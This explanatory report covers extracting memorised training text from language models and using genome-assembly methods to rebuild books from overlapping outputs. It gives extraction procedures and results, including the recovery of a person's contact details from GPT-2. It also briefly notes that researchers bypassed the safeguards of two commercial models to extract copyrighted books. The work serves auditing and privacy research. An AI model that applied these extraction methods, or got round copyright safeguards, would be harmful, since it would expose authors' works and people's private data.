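# Reconstructing memorised training text from overlapping language model outputs

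## What would text assembly add to an audit of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge collection of books, web pages and other documents to predict text one small unit at a time. Most of what it writes is new, but it can also reproduce passages of its training text word for word, which matters to people whose books or personal details are in the collection. A single output usually contains only a piece of a longer source. Text assembly would join these pieces by looking for matching ends. Geneticists have used programs called assemblers to do the same with DNA for decades, because the machines that read DNA also return short pieces of a long sequence.

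### How a model comes to emit its training text

A model reads and writes tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so 50 tokens are roughly 37 words. Given a user's prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling rule picks one token, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Other rules pick at random according to the probabilities, sometimes from only the 40 most probable tokens, so one prompt can lead to many different outputs.

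The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability that a model produces a passage exactly is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a model that assigns each correct token a probability of about 90% and so produces a particular 50-token passage in full about once in 200 attempts. For a 100-token passage, the rate falls to about once in 38,000. Unless every token's probability is close to 100%, long exact runs are far rarer than short ones, which is one reason memorised text tends to surface in pieces.

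*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, a fact about the model, from extraction, a fact about its outputs. A model has memorised a specific text if training has encoded that text in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the text by prompting it. A model can hold text that no known prompt brings out, so an auditor who fails to extract a passage has not shown that the model didn't memorise it.

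Not every exact copy counts as extraction. Anyone can paste the first line of a novel into a chatbot and ask for it back. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and, as a matched control, 3,000 comparable passages from outside it. The model repeated both sets at the same rate. Only this comparison showed that the copying carried no information about memorisation.

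### Why auditors want an amount

Early research set out to show that extraction happens at all. AIhub's *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* (2021) describes the best-known case. Researchers drew 600,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, each about 200 words long, then picked out 1,800 that the model had given suspiciously high probability and checked them by hand. Of these, 604 contained verbatim text from the training set, including news headlines, speeches and software logs. The attack also recovered one person's name, e-mail address, phone number and postal address.

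The 604 memorised examples extracted from GPT-2 showed that extraction was possible, but not how much training text the model had memorised. That number reflects how many samples the researchers had time to inspect as much as what GPT-2 held. A later paper, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, therefore treats it as a loose lower bound for a model trained on 40 gigabytes of text. A privacy regulator who hears of one leaked phone number still needs to know how many more the model holds, and how many queries a stranger would need to extract them.

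Copyright raises a narrower question, because a claim concerns a particular work. Cooper and colleagues objected in their 2025 book study that earlier research reported averages over the training data, which don't show how much of any one book a model has memorised. In their own experiments on 50 books and 17 models, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the whole of the first *Harry Potter*. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting books from production language models* that the judges in both US cases decided by then remarked that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of substantial copying in the outputs. A German court, however, found in a ruling then under appeal that both the outputs and the text encoded in the model can be infringing copies.

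An audit can measure the amount of memorised text in several ways. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports, among other measures, the share of prompts for which at least one of ten outputs contains a long match. This rate is useful for comparing models, but an author can't use it to tell whether the matches all come from one famous paragraph or from throughout the book. For that, the auditor needs to measure coverage, the share of the source text that appears in at least one accepted match.

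Even a coverage figure doesn't show whether the matching text can be put in order without the book. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models further training and then prompted them with plot summaries of short excerpts from books. They drew 100 outputs per excerpt, pooled all the runs of words that also occur in the book, and reported coverage as high as 85–90%. Prospective plaintiffs soon contacted Cooper, hoping to cite the work in court. Cooper's reply was largely negative, because many of the matches are too short to prove memorisation. Cooper adds that even if every match were genuine, the runs would still be scattered among other text, possibly out of order, and arranging them would take a copy of the book.

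Assembly could help address that second objection. If the overlaps among the outputs were enough to put the fragments in order, an auditor could report how much connected text a person without the book could rebuild, which neither a rate nor a coverage figure measures. If the overlaps were not enough, that would confirm that a high coverage figure can describe disconnected phrases. Assembly would not answer everything Cooper raises, because the plot summaries in the prompts also came from the books.

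Some texts need no assembly because the model already produces them almost whole. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few tokens of *Harry Potter*, and it produced the entire book, nearly verbatim and in order. Ahmed and colleagues got 95.8% of the same book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by repeatedly asking it to continue in a single run. But most of their experiments on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. If assembly is useful, it is for books like these, and only where the model has memorised more than it will produce in one run.

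### Shotgun sequencing

No sequencing machine reads a whole human chromosome in one pass. In shotgun sequencing, a laboratory breaks many copies of the DNA at random places and records the letters of each fragment as one "read". Since the copies break in different places, a read from one copy often spans a break in another. A program finds pairs of reads in which the end of one matches the start of the other, and uses these overlaps to restore the order. *Optimal Construction of Hierarchical Overlap Graphs* (2021) states that, for this to work, the reads must together cover the entire genome and overlap enough.

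The vocabulary carries over to text. *The Great Gatsby*, now in the public domain, has a 43-word sentence about "careless people" that Cooper and colleagues got an early Llama model to complete word for word. Suppose that three outputs from some other model each contain six words of it:

```
they smashed up things and creatures
                things and creatures and then retreated


then retreated back into their money
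```

Each line is a read. The first two share "things and creatures", and the second and third share "then retreated". Joining them at these overlaps gives a contig, a longer text built from overlapping reads. This contig has 13 words, more than twice as many as any one read. Coverage of the sentence is 13 words out of 43, or 30%. Depth is the average number of reads that contain a given position of the source. The reads have 18 words in total, so depth is 18 divided by 43, or about 0.4. Within the contig it is about 1.4, because five of the 13 words appear in two reads.

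Depth is the easiest of these terms to misapply to a model. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 100 outputs per excerpt add up to about 100 times the length of each book. DNA reads totalling 100 times the length of an organism's genome would give a depth of about 100. But most of the words in the outputs may not come from the book, and words the model made up add nothing to the depth of any source. Unlike reads, model outputs also do not start at random, independent places in the text.

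### With a reference text and without one

An auditor who holds a reference text, meaning a copy of the suspected source, can find where each output fits in it without assembling the outputs first, much as geneticists map reads to a known genome. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes such a procedure. A search engine first finds training documents that share some wording with the output. For each document, the program finds the longest string it has in common with the output, uses that string as an anchor, and extends the match from there, allowing a set number of differences. It can identify 50-token passages that are either exact copies or near-verbatim ones, meaning identical except for a small, stated number of edits.

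Once an output is matched to a position in the reference text, its order relative to every other matched output is known. An auditor can then measure coverage by marking and counting the matched positions, without using overlaps between outputs. The auditor should be careful not to credit the model with joins that came from the book. Liu and colleagues report, among other statistics, the longest unbroken block of a book that their pooled matches cover, but Cooper warns that such a block may consist of very short matches stitched together. In the same experiments, the longest run within a single output exceeded 460 words, which is much stronger evidence because the model produced those words in sequence. Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction.

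Without a reference text, the auditor must reconstruct the source from the outputs alone. Geneticists call this *de novo* assembly, and only this is assembly in the strict sense. An auditor might lack a reference because the developer has not disclosed the training data, or because the text is a private document that no outsider has. An attacker looking for unknown secrets is in the same position. An auditor who has a copy of the text could also choose to assemble the outputs without consulting it, then use it only to grade the result. This would directly test whether someone without a copy could reconstruct the text.

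The *Gatsby* fragments show how much harder assembly is without the source text. Suppose a fourth output contains the words "then retreated to the library", which the model has invented. An auditor with the novel can see that the sentence does not continue that way, but an auditor without it has two possible successors to the second read, both grammatical and both sharing the same two words with it. Choosing the wrong one produces a misassembly, a contig that joins passages which are not adjacent in any source. Requiring longer overlaps would make such errors rarer but leave fewer reads to join. The auditor would still not know that the full sentence has 43 words, and so could not calculate coverage even from a perfect 13-word contig.

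### What researchers have tried

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a full assembler on a language model's outputs, from finding the overlaps to producing finished contigs. The necessary methods exist in separate literatures. Extraction researchers can get memorised text out of models and match it to a reference, while geneticists can build long sequences from short reads. A few computer scientists have rebuilt ordinary text from fragments, but those fragments came from documents and databases, not language models.

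The closest precedent is *Reconstructing Textual Documents from n-grams* (Gallé and Tealdi, 2015). Organisations sometimes release tables of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) with their counts instead of the documents themselves, believing this protects the full text. Gallé and Tealdi tested that belief on books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain works. They arranged the n-grams in a de Bruijn graph, a structure that genome assemblers also use, and looked for longer passages that must have occurred in the originals however the n-grams are joined. Gallé reports in a summary of the work that they recovered passages averaging 55 words from five-word fragments, and that the longest was about 650 words, or a full page.

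Later results are mixed. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed that an attacker can use a search system's scores to learn which n-grams occur in hidden documents, and can sometimes recover approximate text. However, *When is String Reconstruction using de Bruijn Graphs Hard?* (2025) proves that a version of the reconstruction problem is NP-complete even for strings of two symbols, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This result concerns the worst case, and Gallé and Tealdi's page-long passages show that ordinary prose can be much easier to reconstruct.

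Gallé and Tealdi worked from an n-gram table, which, unlike a set of model outputs, lists every fragment of the documents with exact counts and contains nothing else. They also looked for ways to prevent faithful reconstruction. Removing the rare n-grams made little difference, but adding a small number of fictitious ones, chosen to break the algorithm, prevented it. Language models also produce fictitious text. It isn't designed to defeat an assembler, but there is a lot of it and it reads like real text.

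## How much memorised text can be measured without assembly?

Invented text can mislead an assembler, so it helps to know first what an auditor can measure without one. This depends on the auditor's access to the model. With the model's weights and a copy of the suspected source, an auditor can calculate extraction probabilities without generating any text. If the auditor can only send prompts to a commercial service, they have to collect outputs and compare them with the copy.

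### Calculating an extraction probability

In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe the most common test of memorisation. The auditor splits a piece of training text into a prompt and a target, usually of 50 tokens each, gives the model the prompt, and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the target exactly. The test gives only a yes or a no, and a target that would appear in a third of sampled outputs can still fail it.

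Extraction probability replaces the yes-or-no answer with the probability that a model produces a specific memorised text, given a specific prompt and sampling rule. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues used this measure, which they adopted from earlier work by Hayes and colleagues. The 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model had an extraction probability of 35.2% for one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so someone who kept sending the same prompt would get the exact words about once in every three attempts.

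An auditor with the weights can find this number without sampling. The program feeds the model the prompt and the target together, in a single calculation known as a forward pass. At each position, the program looks up the probability of the token that really comes next in the book, even where the model ranks another token higher. Then it applies the sampling rule. Cooper and colleagues sampled from the 40 most probable tokens, so any token outside those 40 gets a probability of zero and the program scales up the rest to total 100%. The extraction probability is the product of the 50 results, which the program calculates by adding logarithms to avoid numbers too small for a computer to store:

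extraction probability = exp(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₅₀)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first target token, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Doubling the length of a target squares its probability if the tokens are equally predictable throughout. Small differences per token also add up quickly:

| Probability of each token | 50-token target | 100-token target |
|---|---|---|
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
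| 90% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 61% | 37% |

Cooper and colleagues counted a target as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. As the top row of the table shows, this requires an average probability of about 87% per token, and ordinary prose usually allows too many reasonable choices to reach that. When they tested a novel published in 2025, after the models' training, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations met the threshold. It has since become something of a convention. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies it to two newer small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to test a way of suppressing memorised text after training.

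The calculation is exact, but only for one prompt, one sampling rule and one precise wording. If even one token falls outside the top 40, the whole product is zero. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage whose exact wording had zero probability, although the model had at least an 86% chance of producing a version within five token edits of it.

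### From one passage to a whole book

To measure a whole book, Cooper and colleagues slide a window along it. Each window holds 100 tokens, half prompt and half target, and starts 10 characters after the one before:

```
window 1   [----- prompt -----][----- target -----]
window 2     [----- prompt -----][----- target -----]
window 3       [----- prompt -----][----- target -----]
```

*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows, or one every 10 characters. A 50-token target is roughly 200 characters long, so each character falls inside about 20 targets. The researchers wanted this overlap because outsiders rarely know where a developer's software cut a book into training sequences, and a passage that fails from one starting point may succeed from another a few characters away. Sampling would be impractical at this scale. If each target had a 0.1% probability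 of being generated, seeing it once would take about 1,000 outputs on average, or 27 million for the whole book. Computing the probabilities directly takes about 27,000 forward passes.

The program keeps every target that reaches a chosen probability, merges the ones that overlap, and calculates coverage:

coverage = characters inside at least one kept target ÷ characters in the book

Suppose only three targets in *Gatsby* pass, at characters 1,000–1,199, 1,010–1,209 and 1,400–1,599. The first two merge into 210 characters and the third adds 200, so coverage is 410 ÷ 270,870, or 0.15%. The program merges targets by their known positions, so it doesn't have to compare their wording as an assembler would.

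The latest version of the study extends it to 200 books and 14 models, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights. The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. Coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book varied enormously between models, and the best-memorising model had almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta:

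| Model and book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

*Harry Potter* is not typical. Even at the 0.1% threshold, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in Llama 3.1 70B, although many exceeded 10%. These results don't describe Books3 as a whole, because only half of the books were chosen at random. The researchers picked the rest, including bestsellers and books by plaintiffs. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, a website by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, has results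 for each of the 200 books.

Coverage also depends on how much of the book the auditor puts in the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, which are about 600 words of the novel. The longer prompts bring out more of what the model has memorised, but only a user who already has 600 consecutive words of the book can use them. But some stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any prompt length tested, even though the model had memorised most of that book.

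This doesn't mean that someone could rebuild a book this way. Cooper and colleagues point out that the procedure needs at least half the book for the prompts, and that a low-probability target might take 1,000 attempts, with nothing to show which output was right. Text can also count as memorised even if the model is very unlikely to output it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues calibrated thresholds against matched controls and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 queries per passage.

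### Regenerating a whole book

In the sliding-window procedure, every target follows 50 tokens of the real text, so a mistake in one window can't affect the next. Producing a book in one piece is harder because the model has to continue from its own output. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to produce *Harry Potter* this way.

The researchers started with a short passage from the first chapter. The opening line worked, and after some adjustment "Mr. and Mrs. D" alone did too. The program generated 50 tokens, added them to the end of the prompt, and repeated. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest 50 at each step, so the prompt soon contained no text from the researchers' copy of the book. They used beam search instead of sampling. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations (here, eight) and finally picks the most probable. It involves no chance,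 and the same code gave identical text on two different sets of processors.

The output matched the book with a word-level similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match, even though the table above shows that only 43% of the book has an extraction probability of 50% or more. The difference is mostly due to the length of the prompt. The model assigns far higher probabilities to the right words after thousands of tokens of the story than after 50. Beam search also doesn't sample less likely words at random.

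Most of the remaining differences were in formatting and spelling, such as "Mom" for the British "Mum". One line looked invented because Hagrid's excuse for leaving in the first chapter was about returning Sirius Black's motorbike, while the researchers' copy had a different excuse. But the line matched editions from before 2004, and the publisher later changed it to fit the plot of the series. An auditor who compares outputs with a single edition would mark such a line as an error, although the model had memorised genuine text.

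The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program helped it continue by removing its end-of-text marker and inserting the next chapter heading. The heading adds only a few words, but it indicates which chapter comes next. The researchers needed nine attempts, the first three mostly for debugging. The text diverged from the book if the program generated too many tokens per step.

The same program did less well on other texts. Given the first line of Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about the first 68% of the essay, roughly 10,000 words, almost verbatim. Given the opening paragraph of *Sandman Slim*, it named the main characters and later repeated that paragraph, but copied nothing else identifiable from the book.

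### Scoring outputs against a copy

Developers of commercial models usually don't release the weights, and their services don't normally provide the probabilities that the exact calculation needs. An auditor can still collect long outputs and compare them with the book. Ahmed and colleagues developed a three-step procedure for this.

The first step identifies exact matches. A program splits the book and the output into words, finds the longest run of words that the two share, then repeats the search in the text before that run and in the text after it, until no shared words remain. This produces a list of matching blocks in the same order in both texts. A single changed word breaks one long passage into two blocks, so the second step merges neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is small and has nearly the same length in the book and the output. The third step filters out blocks that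 are still short. The procedure merges and filters twice:

| | Largest gap merged | Largest difference between the gap in the book and the gap in the output | Shortest block kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 2 words | 1 word | 20 words |
| Second pass | 10 words | 3 words | 100 words |

The strict first pass ensures that the looser second pass joins only substantial passages. In one passage of *Frankenstein* produced by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, small differences split the match into six blocks. The first pass joined the middle four, leaving three blocks, each with more than 20 but fewer than 100 words. The second pass joined these into one block of 141 words, which the procedure kept. In a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* produced by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exact matches were so short and scattered that the procedure kept none of them.

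The final score, near-verbatim recall, is a simple fraction:

near-verbatim recall = matched words in the surviving blocks ÷ words in the book

The words inside merged gaps don't count. With its 100-word minimum, this score is much stricter than the coverage reported by Liu and colleagues. Their method accepts matches of five words and, as Cooper points out, counts each one everywhere the phrase occurs in the book, so percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

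Near-verbatim recall also misses some extraction. If a model produces a long passage from chapter 5 and then a shorter one from chapter 2, the program matches the chapter 5 passage first. It then compares the text before that passage in the book only with the text before it in the output, so it never finds the chapter 2 passage. It also counts repeated passages only once. Ahmed and colleagues accepted these losses because they preferred missing some extraction to claiming too much, and the loss may be small for a single continuous output. Separate outputs have no natural order, so the score would be a poor choice for them unless the auditor ran it on each output and pooled the results.

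### Four commercial models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked for more, supplying no further text from the book. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, simply complied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to bypass safeguards. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

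| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The table's figures should not be used to rank the models, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and report the best run they found. The GPT-4.1 figure is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, so the run did not measure how much of the other sixteen it had memorised. Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words, all in blocks of at least 100.

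Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. At the other extreme, Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was 1.3%, but that novel is much longer, and the matched text still came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late to be in the training data, and none of the four models got past the opening step.

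These figures are now more than a year old. Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface by the end of November 2025, but in December the researchers found that their procedure still worked on some of the systems they had tested. Later models have different training data and safeguards, so an auditor would have to measure them separately.

### Continuing one passage at a time

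Repeatedly asking a model to continue a book resembles primer walking, a method geneticists use to read a long stretch of DNA in order. A laboratory reads one section, then makes a short piece of DNA that matches the end of it, called a primer, to start the next read. Each read begins where the previous one stopped, so the laboratory doesn't have to put the reads in order afterwards. The model's outputs are also already in order, because each one continues from the end of the last.

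They also have a weakness that primer walking lacks. A wrong sentence from the model becomes part of the prompt for everything after it, whereas a sequencing machine's misreading of a letter doesn't change the DNA. *Harry Potter* is about 106,000 tokens long, so generating it 50 tokens at a time takes more than 2,100 steps. If every error ended the run, and each step carried the same independent risk, an even chance of finishing the book would require an error rate below one in 3,000 steps.

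Some errors don't stop a model from reproducing later text. The copy of *Harry Potter* that Cooper and colleagues generated omits occasional lines but then continues, and an earlier attempt recovered chapters 1 to 9, diverged from the book, and then recovered chapter 12. The chapter headings that the program inserted may have helped the model return to the text. Other runs end for reasons unrelated to memorisation, such as a refusal or a server error.

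Gradual drift from the original text is the hardest failure to notice without a copy of it. In Ahmed and colleagues' example from *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 kept the characters, the setting and roughly the right events but wrote its own sentences. Near-verbatim recall was zero, but a reader who had never seen the book would have had no reason to stop.

Ahmed and colleagues extracted more text from GPT-4.1 than in their original runs when they restarted it at the beginning of each chapter and tried again after refusals. But each restart required another sentence from the book. The output was also no longer continuous, and the researchers had to use their copy of the book to pool the matching blocks from separate runs.

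### What is left for assembly

Assembly could be useful for books such as *Beloved*. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised a good deal of it, but perhaps not enough to produce the book in one run. The model has memorised so little of *Sandman Slim* that there is almost nothing to join.

The strongest case for assembly is an auditor who has no reference text. Coverage and near-verbatim recall both require a copy of the book, as does the exact calculation, which takes the target text as input. An auditor with the weights could still calculate the probability of anything the model generates, but a high value might only mean that the text is a stock phrase. The auditor could also have the model continue a known opening line, but couldn't tell where the output left the source. If runs from different starting points produced the same long passage, this might be some evidence that the passage was memorised,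 and the overlap would show how the runs fit together.

If an auditor has a copy of the text but no access to the model's probabilities, assembly is useful only for testing whether someone without a copy could put the outputs in order.

When runs break off early, whether they can be joined depends largely on where they start. Llama 3.1 70B stopped following "The Case for Reparations" after about 68% of the essay. A second run from the 60% mark could overlap with the first and, if it went further, extend it, but one from the 75% mark would leave a gap that no assembler could close. Restarting at chapter openings creates the same problem whenever a run fails before reaching the next chapter. An auditor without a copy of the text also has to find the later starting points in the model's own outputs.

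## How do assembly methods join overlapping fragments?

Even when a model's outputs overlap, a program still has to decide which ones to join. Genome assemblers do this in two main ways: some compare whole reads with each other, while others first cut the reads into short runs of equal length. The opening of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* (1859) is a good test for both, because it keeps repeating itself. In lower case and without commas, its first four clauses have 24 words:

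```
it was the best of times it was the worst of times
it was the age of wisdom it was the age of foolishness
```

Suppose an auditor has five reads of nine words each:

| Read | Text | Position in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it was the best of times it was the | words 1–9 |
| 2 | best of times it was the worst of times | words 4–12 |
| 3 | the worst of times it was the age of | words 9–17 |
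| 4 | it was the age of wisdom it was the | words 13–21 |
| 5 | age of wisdom it was the age of foolishness | words 16–24 |

The assembler receives only the text of the reads, in no particular order, and has to work out the positions.

### The shortest text that fits

The simplest definition of the right answer is the shortest text that contains every read, which computer scientists call the shortest common superstring. No known algorithm finds it efficiently in every case, so programs often use a greedy method, which repeatedly joins the two reads with the longest overlap and treats the result as a new read. Here it joins read 1 to read 2 and read 4 to read 5 (six shared words each), then read 3 to read 4 (five words) and read 2 to read 3 (four words). The reads total 45 words, and subtracting the 21 shared words leaves 24, the correct length.

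Shorter reads produce a wrong answer. The first two clauses alone have 12 words and yield ten three-word reads. The shortest text that contains all ten has 11 words: "was the best of times it was the worst of times". Dickens wrote "it was the" twice, but one copy accounts for both reads, so the opening "it" disappears. Swapping "best" and "worst" gives another 11-word text that fits just as well.

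More repetition makes the loss of text worse. Gallé uses the example "rose is a rose is a rose", which has seven words but only three different pairs of neighbouring words. All three pairs fit into "rose is a rose", so the shortest reconstruction leaves out three words.

Slides from a University of Virginia course list three problems with this definition: repeats, the lack of an efficient solution, and no allowance for errors in the reads. *Supregraph* (Bankevich, 2026) adds that the reads may not contain enough information to rebuild the whole text. A method that always returns one complete answer can't show when this is the case.

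### Overlap, layout and consensus

The older family of assemblers finds overlaps between reads, puts the reads in order, and merges them into one text. Comparing every read with every other soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of ordered pairs grows from 20 for five reads to almost 100 million for 10,000 outputs.

A program can avoid most of these comparisons by building an index that lists the reads containing each k-mer (a run of k consecutive words), then comparing only reads that share a k-mer. In the approach described in slides from the University of Illinois (2022), the index rules out the vast majority of pairs, and a slower alignment method, which can allow for small differences, checks the rest. The k-mers have to be long enough to be distinctive. All five Dickens reads contain "it was the", so a three-word index rules out none of the ten unordered pairs, while a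 four-word index rules out four.

If the overlaps must match exactly, the program can use a suffix array instead. A suffix array lists every ending of every read in alphabetical order, where an ending can be anything from the whole read to just its last word. Endings that begin with the same words are next to each other, so the program can look up the opening words of one read and quickly find the reads that end with them.

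The results form an overlap graph, a network in which each read is a node and an arrow links it to any read that could follow it. The program ignores overlaps below a chosen minimum length. In the example, only one setting gives the right text:

| Minimum overlap | Links between different reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 1→2, 3→4, 4→5 | Two separate contigs, of 12 and 16 words |
| 4 words | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→5 | The full 24 words |
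| 3 words | The same four, plus 1→4 and 4→1 | Two false links |
| 2 words | The same six, plus 3→5 | Two false links and a redundant one |

The false link from read 1 to read 4 produces "it was the best of times it was the age of wisdom", which is good English but skips a clause. The false link from read 4 back to read 1 creates a loop. *An External-Memory Algorithm for String Graph Construction* (2014) explains that perfect reads from a text without significant repeats give a graph with no loops and only one possible order. Chance overlaps and long repeats can create loops, while errors and missing reads can split the graph. How long an overlap should be before an auditor trusts it depends on how common the shared words are.

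The link from read 3 to read 5 is correct but unnecessary, because going through read 4 gives the same 16 words. Removing all such links produces what Eugene Myers called a string graph in 2005. The algorithm in *Parallel String Graph Construction and Transitive Reduction for De Novo Genome Assembly* (2020) finds pairs of reads with both a direct link and a two-step route, removes the redundant direct links, and repeats until nothing changes. At a depth of 50, where each read may overlap dozens of later ones, this greatly simplifies the graph. It does not remove the false link from read 1 to read 4, because that link gives a different text from the route through reads 2 and 3.

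Assemblers usually also discard contained reads, whose whole text appears inside a longer read. A sixth read saying "it was the worst of times" would add nothing to read 2. But when a text repeats itself, a contained read can be the only link between two others. Here is a different set of reads from the same passage:

```
best of times it was the worst of times
                               of times it was the

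it was the age of wisdom
```

The middle read connects the other two, but its five words also occur near the start of the top read. The program therefore treats it as contained in the top read and discards it. The remaining two reads do not overlap, so the contig breaks. Bankevich shows that such breaks occur even with error-free reads that cover the entire source.

Once the graph is clean, the layout step follows the links to find where each read starts. Read 2 shares six of its nine words with read 1, so it starts three words later, at word 4. Read 3 starts at word 9. The consensus step then goes through the text position by position. Where the reads differ, it typically chooses the word that appears in most of them.

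### De Bruijn graphs

The other family of assemblers builds a de Bruijn graph, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, without comparing reads with each other. The program chooses a value of k and cuts every read into k-mers. Each k-mer becomes an arrow, or edge, from a node labelled with its first k − 1 words to a node labelled with its last k − 1 words. With k = 3, for example, "was the best" becomes an edge from "was the" to "the best". Identical nodes merge, so reads that share k − 1 consecutive words are connected at a node.

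The five Dickens reads contain 15 different three-word runs, which give this graph:

```
it was    → was the
was the   → the best → best of → of times
was the   → the worst → worst of → of times
was the   → the age → age of
of times  → times it → it was
age of    → of wisdom → wisdom it → it was
age of    → of foolishness
```

The source text is a route through this graph. With a count of how often each k-mer occurs in the source, the program can look for an Eulerian trail, a route that uses each edge exactly as many times as its k-mer occurs. For example, the route must use the edge for "it was the" four times. According to CPHG's *Genome assembly*, another set of course slides, the graph must be connected for such a trail to exist, and every node must have as many arrivals as departures, except that the starting node may have one extra departure and the final node one extra arrival.

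Pavel Pevzner, Haixu Tang and Michael Waterman brought this approach to genome assembly in 2001, and Bals, van Krieken and colleagues (2025) credit it with remarkable progress in the field. An Eulerian trail is easy to find, whereas the equivalent task in an overlap graph is to find a route that visits every read, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case.

However, there may be many Eulerian trails, and only one of them gives the source text. With exact counts and k = 3, six different texts fit the Dickens passage, because the "best", "worst" and "wisdom" clauses can come in any order before "foolishness". Gallé notes that the number of trails grows roughly with the factorials of the number of connections at each node. Bals and colleagues use this ambiguity to protect privacy by computing the largest k at which at least a chosen number of reconstructions remain possible. For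 the Dickens passage, six texts still fit at k = 4, but only one fits at k = 5.

A program can also guess which branch to follow. Espiritu and Cash tested this in a preliminary way on four-word runs recovered from ten emails, using a greedy method that favours long, plausible reconstructions even though they may be incorrect. The overall meaning survived, but the program could not tell for certain where one email ended and the next began. They did not have a language model choose between the branches because the emails come from a public dataset that the model may have seen in training, so it might have recalled the text instead of recovering it from the fragments. An auditor who used a language model to join another model's outputs would have the same problem.

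### What a larger k gains and loses

Assemblers usually stop at every branch rather than guess which way to go. The paths they can safely output are unbranched, meaning each node along the way has only one way in and one way out. Each of the seven lines in the k = 3 graph is one such path. The longest, such as "was the best of times", have only five words. They are shorter than the nine-word reads the program started with because cutting up the reads discarded the information about which k-mers came from the same read.

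With k = 7, the nodes are six-word runs. No run of six words occurs twice in the passage, so the graph has no branches, but it falls into three parts:

```
it was the best of times it was the worst of times
the worst of times it was the age of
it was the age of wisdom it was the age of foolishness
```

All three contigs are correct, and two of them are longer than any read. The program can't join them because it connects two reads only if they overlap by at least k − 1 words, here six. Reads 2 and 3 share four words, and reads 3 and 4 share five. An overlap assembler with a minimum of four words would use both overlaps.

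Choosing k is therefore a compromise. A small k merges different passages that use the same phrase. A larger k keeps them apart, but reads then need longer overlaps to connect, and any read shorter than k drops out. No single value suits a source if some parts are covered by many more reads than others, since a k that works where there are many reads may leave gaps where there are few. Some assemblers build graphs with several values of k, one after another, for this reason.

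### Rebuilding books from word counts

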